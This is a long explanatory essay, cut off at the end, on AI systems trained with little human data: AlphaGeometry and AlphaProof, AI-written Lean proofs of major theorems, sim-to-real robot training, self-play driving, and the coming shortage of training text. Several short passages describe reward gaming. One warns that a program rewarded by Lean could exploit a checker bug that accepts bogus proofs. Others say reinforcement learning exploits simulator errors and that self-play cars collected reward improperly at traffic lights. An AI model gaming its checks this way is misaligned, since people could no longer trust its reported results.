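Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that a colleague can fill in. Rewriting such a proof so that a computer can check it is slow and requires expertise. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote that this difficulty kept machine learning out of most of mathematics. They called the shortage of translated proofs "a data bottleneck" in geometry, where there were hardly any Lean proofs to learn from. Like Feigenbaum, they described the limits of existing methods to introduce another one.

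### AlphaGeometry

Trinh and colleagues built AlphaGeometry at Google DeepMind. Its training used neither human proofs nor human problems. A program produced the examples in four steps:

1. It draws a random figure, adding one object at a time, such as a triangle, a midpoint or the centre of a circle.
2. A deduction engine applies rules of geometry, and algebra for angles, ratios and lengths, until it finds no new facts.
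3. For each fact, the program traces the deductions back to a small set of premises that are enough to prove it, and drops the rest of the figure.
4. If some of those premises introduce points that the fact can be stated without, the program moves them out of the problem and into the proof.

The last step deals with the hardest part of olympiad geometry, which is choosing extra points, called auxiliary points, to add to the figure. Many proofs need them, but a deduction engine can reason only about points already in the figure, and there are infinitely many to choose from. A random figure already contains plenty of extra points, so the program only has to work out afterwards which ones helped.

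Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and another point E on the line AB. Suppose also that the engine has no built-in rule about isosceles triangles. It deduces from the midpoint that BD = DC. Since AB = AC and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, their corresponding sides are equal, so the angles at B and C are equal. Tracing this fact back shows that it depends on AB = AC and the midpoint D, but not on E. Stating the fact requires only A, B and C, so D becomes part of the proof instead of the problem. In the finished example, the premise is AB = AC, the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, and the solution is "construct the midpoint D of BC" followed by the deductions.

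A language model trained on such examples learns to suggest useful points. On a new problem, the engine first deduces everything it can. If it doesn't reach the goal, the model proposes a point, the engine runs again with that point added to the figure, and the two steps repeat.

Nearly a billion random figures yielded 100 million different theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs used auxiliary points. The model was small, with 151 million parameters, and trained only on these theorems and proofs. Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 geometry problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They had translated the problems into a special geometry language, which could express three-quarters of the olympiad's geometry problems.

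| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by handwritten rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry with a fifth of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

People wrote the deduction engine, which solved 14 problems without any learning. Adding handwritten rules for choosing points, based on human experience, raised the total to 18, while adding the trained model instead raised it to 25. Adding GPT-4, which had learned from a vast amount of human text, raised it only to 15. But GPT-4 was a general model working from instructions and a few examples, so its score doesn't show what a specialised model could have learned from human geometry proofs, and nobody had enough of those proofs to find out. AlphaGeometry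 solved only 4 fewer problems when it was trained on a fifth of the generated data.

For this kind of geometry, machine learning needed no human proofs. People still supplied the rules of deduction and the list of ways to extend a figure, but only once. The method is hard to extend to other fields because it needs one program to generate random but sensible situations and another to quickly work out what follows from them. Trinh and colleagues cited combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, as a field where even the basic formal definitions were still immature.

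### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, works in Lean, so it can attempt problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a descendant of AlphaZero. The position is the list of remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. A network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search looks ahead. When a tactic splits a goal, as `constructor` did above, the program has to prove every part, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

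Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs new theorems to practise on. Far too few problems were available in Lean, so DeepMind collected about 1 million that people had written in ordinary language and trained a model to translate them into Lean, a task called automatic formalisation.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on these translations, along with further explanations that the model generated. The model then practised on problems that experts had already translated. Whenever AlphaProof could prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's, DeepMind added the attempt to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The resulting translator produced several versions of each problem, and DeepMind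 ran it over the collection again as it improved, producing about 80 million Lean statements in all.

Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time, and in combinatorics only a third of the time. But a mistranslated statement can still be good practice. For example, (a − b) + b = a for all integers. If the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, the Lean version is false, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as often as it tries to prove them, so it can find this counterexample, and Lean can confirm it. The disproof is correct mathematics even though the statement differs from the original problem.

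For a final result, the formal statement does have to match what the author meant. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people wanted to prove, so a person still has to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

### How AlphaProof trains

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The tactics in those steps came to about 5 million tokens, or one for every 60,000 tokens in the first stage.

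In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a scheduling program picked statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove, and allowed more search time for those it had failed on before. The scheduler favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, since AlphaProof had little to learn from statements that were too easy or too hard. Lean checked each result, and only successful proofs and disproofs became training data. Throughout this stage, a tenth of the training data still came from Mathlib. The stage took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a day. Translating the problems had taken about 100,000.

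If ordinary search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for that problem. Gemini writes variants of it, guided by 791 examples of how to vary a problem. The variants include special cases, generalisations, analogous problems and possible intermediate steps. For an inequality that should hold for every n, a variant might set n = 3 or add an assumption. Gemini then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of exercises close to the original problem, more than any human collection contains for one hard problem. A copy of the network trains on them by reinforcement learning while it keeps trying the original problem.

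Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Experts had translated all of them by hand.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
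| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

After training on variants, the system solved about 15 percent more of the olympiad problems than it did with the longest search, but this took a thousand times as much compute. Reinforcement learning before the test also helped. The final network solved about 30 percent of the olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps.

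At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the olympiad's number theory problems and 72.6 percent of its algebra problems, but only 20.3 percent of its combinatorics problems, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The translator also did worst on combinatorics. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less useful practice, or combinatorics may be harder to handle in Lean. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't include a version trained without Mathlib's proofs or the initial text, so they can't show how much AlphaProof depended on either.

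### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tried its systems on that year's olympiad problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one of the combinatorics problems took more than a day. Four of the five required an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, before a proof could begin. Gemini guessed 500 answers to each of these four. AlphaProof then disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 percent of those to another, but only 7 percent of those to the hardest.

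AlphaProof solved three problems after training for two to three days on variants of each, while contestants have only four and a half hours for each day's three problems. One of the three it solved was the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a newer version of the geometry program, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

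As a side experiment, DeepMind ran the problems through its automatic translator, which correctly translated the same three that AlphaProof solved. Hand translation may therefore not have been essential for those three, but experts still had to check the automatic versions.

AlphaProof's remaining human inputs were substantial:

- the code and mathematical text used in pre-training;
- Mathlib's definitions, theorems and proofs;
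- about 1 million problems;
- the experts' translations, both for training the translator and for the contest.

AlphaProof only partly escaped the need for human data. It needed only a small starting set of human proofs in checkable form, and it found most of its training proofs itself. It needed far more human problems, but these could be in ordinary language, and people had already written plenty. Developers also train language models by checking final answers in ordinary language, which avoids translation into a formal language but leaves the reasoning unchecked.

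### Fermat's Last Theorem

By 2026, general-purpose models could do much of the translation that had once taken so much work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to put a modern proof into Lean. He had £1 million for five years and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

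In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that its model Claude had written in 11 days. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own next steps. They shared a chart of how the theorems depended on one another, and produced about 13 million lines of Lean. Earlier attempts without the chart had failed because the agents lost track of the project, but the finished proof reused some of the work from those attempts.

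Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, but no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. They sometimes suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. But the agents had a great deal of earlier human work to follow. Their proof uses a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, builds on Mathlib, and adapts 106 files from two other Lean projects, one of them Buzzard's. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes the model's training data, so it is unknown how much human-written Lean contributed to the model's skill.

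The agents also had to write their own intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes could waste time, but they couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false lemma.

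Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed that it passed the checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he wrote that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the proof, since it appears to follow the early literature faithfully. The speed of the translation excited him because it could soon make it possible to check modern research as it appears. He also noted that the main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. People had already written a Lean proof for the smaller odd primes.

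The checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that let Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A program that earns rewards from Lean might discover and learn to exploit such a bug. Anthropic had also run its proof through nanoda, a separately written checker, which is less likely to have the same faults. Another tool confirmed that the proof's final statement matched a reference version.

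In November, Anthropic reproduced the proof with an early version of its next model. Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had done this with general tools and a shared database, instead of the specialised platform used the first time.

### The enormous theorem

In mathematics, a group describes symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a complete Lean version of the proof, 43.1 million lines long. Engineers and mathematicians at the company had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce it.

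People seem to have had a larger role here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) says that the company gave the agents a blueprint at the start. The project followed the original human proof and lists 715 papers and books. The final statement is also harder for a person to check than Fermat's, because it depends on correct definitions of all the groups in the classification.

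The human literature contained errors. Cureton and colleagues reported a flaw in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem another way. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported 34 major gaps in the literature and said the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had helped repair the one in this argument, using a theory Solomon developed in 1976. The agents could not simply copy the published proof, but the repair still drew on human expertise.

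In November, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives its length as about 16 million lines. This version, the Fermat proof and the classification total about 72 million lines, roughly thirty times as many as Mathlib. The line count exaggerates the amount of mathematics, since by Claude's own assessment about a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. Still, checkable proofs are no longer scarce in the fields these projects cover. The agents produced them by translating and repairing human mathematics, so they reduced the need for people to write Lean proofs much more than the need for people's mathematical ideas.

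### New theorems

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was different because no published proof existed to translate. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in such a fluid become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

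OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about how much the agents relied on unpublished human work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Checking the proof can't settle this, because a valid proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

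Anthropic gave more detail on how Claude used earlier work after finding a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers. Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

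*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

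These problems had no published solutions, so no program could have learned to solve them by imitating one. However, mathematicians had posed the problems, and a ranking by mentions favours those that people have written about most. The count therefore shows that AI can answer questions people found important, but it doesn't test whether AI can choose such questions itself. Choosing them takes a sense of what is interesting or beautiful in mathematics, which Hubert and colleagues regarded as an open research question.

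## Robots and vehicles trained in simulation

The rules of Go and the core of Lean are exact, so whatever a program learns by practising with them stays true. A program that controls a robot can practise on the real machine, which is slow and causes damage, or in a physics engine, which is fast but only approximate.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) described how Google ran between 6 and 14 physical robot arms for two months to collect about 800,000 attempts at picking things up, while people replaced the objects in the bins. AlphaGo Zero played six times as many complete games in three days. The usual alternative to this kind of practice is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the movements. This gives better examples, but each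 hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's work.

Robots therefore seemed to need either long experience in the real world or human demonstrations. A simulator could supply practice more cheaply, but it was unclear whether skills learned there would work on a real machine.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A physics engine typically treats a robot as rigid parts joined by ideal motors, but real motors respond late and unevenly, gears rub, and soft ground gives way. Reinforcement learning makes these mismatches more harmful because it favors whatever movements earn the most reward, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong.

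Domain randomisation changes the simulator's physics at random from one practice run to the next. Let ξ stand for the uncertain quantities, such as friction, weights and delays, and P for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then looks for the policy π (the rule by which the robot chooses its actions) that maximises

E_{ξ∼P}[R(π, ξ)],

the average reward R over all these versions of the physics, instead of the reward in a single version that engineers believe to be correct.

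Suppose a robot has to slide a box to a mark 1 metre away and may push it twice. A box that leaves the robot's hand at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². If the simulator always sets μ to 0.5, the robot can learn to push once at 3.13 m/s, which stops the box on the mark every time. On a real floor where μ is 0.33, the same push sends the box 1.52 metres.

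If the simulator instead draws μ at random between 0.2 and 0.8, no single speed works, so training favours a policy of pushing gently first, at 1 m/s, and observing the distance d that the box slides. Because distance grows with the square of speed, the second push should have a speed of √((1 − d)/d) m/s. On the floor where μ is 0.33, d is 0.155 metres, the second push is 2.34 m/s, and the box stops on the mark. The robot doesn't need to know the friction, even if the simulator never used that exact value.

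During training, a policy with some memory can learn to test the floor and adjust its steps, which lets it adapt to the real world while it works. Without memory, or without a chance to test the floor, it can learn only a compromise, such as walking with short, careful steps. Randomisation also can't prepare a robot for something the simulator leaves out, like a sticky patch partway across the floor. Engineers can reduce that problem by measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator.

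### Walking

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Its motors contain springs and are hard to describe with equations, so Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, measured them instead. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, divides their method into four steps:

1. Model the robot's body as rigid links, with some randomness in the model.
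2. Train a network on data from the real motors to predict the turning force that each command produces.
3. Train a walking policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator that combines the two models.
4. Run the policy on the real robot.

Collecting the motor data took less than four minutes because all 12 motors could supply data at once. The simulator ran nearly a thousand times faster than real time, and the policy learned to walk in about four hours on a desktop computer. The real ANYmal then moved a quarter faster than its previous record, and another policy enabled it to get up after a fall. Nobody showed it how to walk, but the researchers wrote the reward, which included penalties for wasteful or jerky movement.

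The next project, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), took the robot outdoors. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues first trained a teacher policy using information available only in a simulator, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground under each foot. They then trained a student to copy the teacher's actions using only the recent history of the robot's joints and body movements. To match those actions, the student had to infer what the ground was like from how its legs had just moved, much as the box-pushing robot judged the floor from its first push. This is imitation learning with a program as the demonstrator, and AlphaFold 2's second network benefited from a similar arrangement.

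The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without using cameras. The policy also controlled two ANYmal robots in an underground robotics contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not fail in four one-hour missions.

Training has since become much faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once and trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough ground in about twenty. Training on physical robots has become faster too. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues reported in *DayDreamer* (2022) that a real four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour, without a simulator, using a forerunner of DreamerV3.

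Robots can therefore learn to walk without any human demonstrations, though a few minutes of motor measurements are still useful for the simulator. Recordings of people are still used for humanoid robots that have to dance or move naturally, because human movement is part of the goal.

### Drone racing

Racing drones fly close to their physical limits, where small errors in a simulator matter more. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a drone that steers using its own camera and motion sensors. Its policy learned by trial and error in simulation, in less than an hour on a workstation. The team then flew the real drone around the track and recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation. About 50 seconds of flight was enough to model these differences, and Swift finished training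 in the corrected simulator.

It then raced three human champions on an indoor track that they had practised on for a week.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Twenty-five races are too few to establish that it was the better pilot, but they show that it could fly at a similar level without learning from any human flights. It was less adaptable than its human opponents, who could often fly on after hitting a gate. Swift had not learned to do this, and a change in lighting could have confused its vision. As with ANYmal, researchers used real data to correct the simulator, and the policy learned by practicing in simulation.

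### Driving

Unlike a racing drone, which can mostly ignore its opponent, a car has to share the road with people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used self-play to train a single policy that controlled all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator varied their characteristics and reward weights, so that some drove more aggressively than others. It could produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and training covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

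A driving policy trained in the Gigaflow simulator, without any human driving data, beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. nuPlan and Waymax use traffic recorded on real roads. In Gigaflow, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

The policy drove those 17.5 years among copies of itself, in a world simpler than a city street. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps and that all its road users followed the same dynamics. The policy also received lists of positions and speeds instead of camera images, as self-play driving policies generally did until *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one on simulated camera views. The benchmark results show that the policy can decide where to steer when it knows what is around it, but not that it can recognise a cyclist in the rain or cope with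 events missing from the simulator.

Human behaviour is another difficulty, because deciding who goes first at a junction is a version of the corridor problem. Designers can write traffic law into the reward, which settles many such questions, but the law doesn't cover how drivers negotiate a crowded merge. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the self-play policy for staying close to a model trained on human driving, much as Diplodocus stayed close to a model of human Diplomacy players.

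Attempts to build on Gigaflow have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained without human data on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers eventually hope to use them. The cars crossed junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they collected reward improperly at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate, as one would expect from drivers that had only met copies of themselves. They also scored below Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. *SHRED* (2026) tries to make the traffic more realistic by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and goals, again without recorded trajectories.

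It is unclear how much self-play itself contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with versions that also controlled up to ten others in the same simulator, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Fast simulated practice may matter more than whether the policy also controls the other cars.

In simulation, driving policies no longer need any recordings of human drivers. However, no published self-play policy seems to have driven on public roads yet without some help from human data.

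### The Rubik's cube hand and the return to demonstrations

A robot hand turning an object is harder to simulate than a walking robot, which touches the ground in a few places, or a drone, which touches nothing in flight. The hand makes many small contacts at once, and each depends on the exact friction and softness of both surfaces. Cloth and string are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape.

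OpenAI made the best-known attempt to train a robot for the real world in simulation alone. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand with automatic domain randomisation. Training began with one version of the physics. The program then varied quantities such as the size of the cube, widening each range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowing it when the policy did badly. The policy showed clear signs of using its memory to adapt to the real hand as it worked.

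The hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It solved the cube in 60 percent of attempts with a moderate scramble and 20 percent with the hardest kind. A conventional program computed which faces to turn, so the failures came from handling the cube. Akkaya and colleagues showed that a skill this complicated could transfer from simulation to a real hand, but it took a huge amount of practice with one object and was still unreliable.

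OpenAI later closed its robotics team, which had worked hard to avoid needing real data. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said on a podcast in 2021 that a shortage of data had held its work back and that other fields had plenty.

Other laboratories relied on people for training data. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Google trained *RT-1* on about 130,000 demonstrations, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. This is expensive, but a demonstration on a real robot contains the correct physics, including everything that engineers don't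 know how to simulate.

### The "100,000-year data gap"

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a comparison with language models to estimate how many demonstrations a general-purpose robot would need in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). In a talk that autumn, *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he explained that the 100,000-year figure comes from converting the words and images in a large model's training data into time. For text alone, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 84,000 years to read.

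According to The Robot Report, Goldberg argued that the gap would prevent robots from gaining real-world skills as quickly as chatbots had gained theirs, contrary to the expectations of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He proposed using conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Better robots would attract more customers and produce more data, in what Goldberg calls a "data flywheel". He is chief scientist of Ambi Robotics, a company that could benefit from this approach.

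The estimate is hard to use as a forecast because it assumes that robots need about as much experience as language models need text, which nobody has established. Years of experience can also accumulate quickly. A hundred thousand robots working continuously would produce 100,000 years of data in one year, and Gigaflow could simulate that many years of driving in about 100 days on a single machine. The Rubik's cube hand still dropped the cube after 13,000 years of simulated practice, which suggests that the accuracy and variety of experience matter at least as much as its length.

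In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that human skill depends heavily on touch, which videos and most teleoperation systems don't record, so more of the same demonstrations would not give robots dexterous hands. Some later evidence is against him. The designer of the humanoid test in Scientific American had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone after learning from more demonstrations, and the designer admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" such methods. This is evidence that more human demonstrations can teach robots some dexterous skills without touch data.

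### Handling objects in late 2026

Google DeepMind's models show what large collections of robot data can now achieve. The first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, combined a language model with thousands of hours of teleoperated demonstrations. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the model of that name, from the same family of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids in two Mercedes-Benz plants, where they picked loose metal brackets from a bin and put them in the right containers. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

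The result came from a proof of concept, and 宋 (2026) noted in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts or the speed of the line. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped only a little on the real production line. The 96 percent success rate therefore describes a system prepared for this particular job, and even a 4 percent failure rate would be costly on a production line.

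A smaller model that runs on the robot itself provides further evidence on the need for robot data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the model's training data as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that adapting the model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. On one new robot, its success rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 percent as the hours of data per task increased, while its predecessor's rose only from 13.3 to 33.3 percent. The newer model learns more from each demonstration, but it still improves when people provide more. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that the model is weak at tasks unlike those in its training data.

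The larger surprise of 2026 came from general language models. OpenAI did not present GPT-6 Astra as a robotics model, but *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within weeks of its release, an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and got it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. On 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that it also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. By November, language models held the top two places, ahead of every model built for robots, in an index that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compiles from several benchmarks. Even so, most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

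In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Nobody demonstrated the tasks. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task ten times in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts in the new rooms, and the next two models succeeded in 43 and 41.

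| System | Task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting metal brackets, real robot | 96% | Gasgoo |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox lid, real robot | 93% (earlier model: 0%) | 智东西 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, real robot | 52% (earlier model: 0%) | 智东西 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 tasks, real two-armed robots | 41.2% | 量子位 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks, simulated humanoid | 61% | Artificial Analysis |

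The toolbox and dustpan figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The rows use different tasks and robots, so they don't rank the two systems.

In the simulated test, the models could work out what to do, but they failed where success depended on a firm grip or on soft material. When the robot had nothing to carry, every model walked it to its goal every time, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

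Language models that control robots also rely on other programs for some of the movement. Anthropic found that the models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The models need no demonstrations of the particular task, but they use what they learned in pre-training on human text.

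Simulation now helps mainly by multiplying human examples. Systems start from a small number of human demonstrations and vary the objects and their positions. In *NVIDIA Announces Isaac GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA reported generating 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human work. Adding them to real data improved its robot model's performance by 40 percent over real data alone, the company said. Google's Gemini 4 Argon generates simulated training data from real scenes, according to Gasgoo, so engineers have to build fewer simulated scenes by hand. Generated scenes can still differ from reality in ways that matter for training, for example if simulated cloth doesn't fold like real cloth.

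Robots that handle objects have only partly escaped the need for human-generated data. They can learn a new task from a few hundred demonstrations or fewer, and language models can do some tasks after practice alone, but the most reliable systems still learn from large amounts of real robot data, much of which people produced by controlling the robots.

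## The forecast shortage of human text for language models

Goldberg measured the shortage of robot data by comparing it with the data available to language models, which could learn from the internet. Other researchers had by then been warning for several years that the internet would not be enough for language models either.

### Why larger models need more text

During pre-training, a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. A common form is

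L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A larger model reduces only the second term. If D stops growing because the text has run out, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes.

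Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens, and training it takes 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. With a hundred times as much computing power, the best choice is ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, or 20 trillion tokens, and another hundredfold increase raises the amount of text to 200 trillion tokens.

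*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power spent on pre-training grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3 percent. The best amount of training text grows with the square root of computing power, so the demand for text doubles each year. At these rates, demand would soon exceed supply almost regardless of how much text is available now.

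### The Villalobos forecasts

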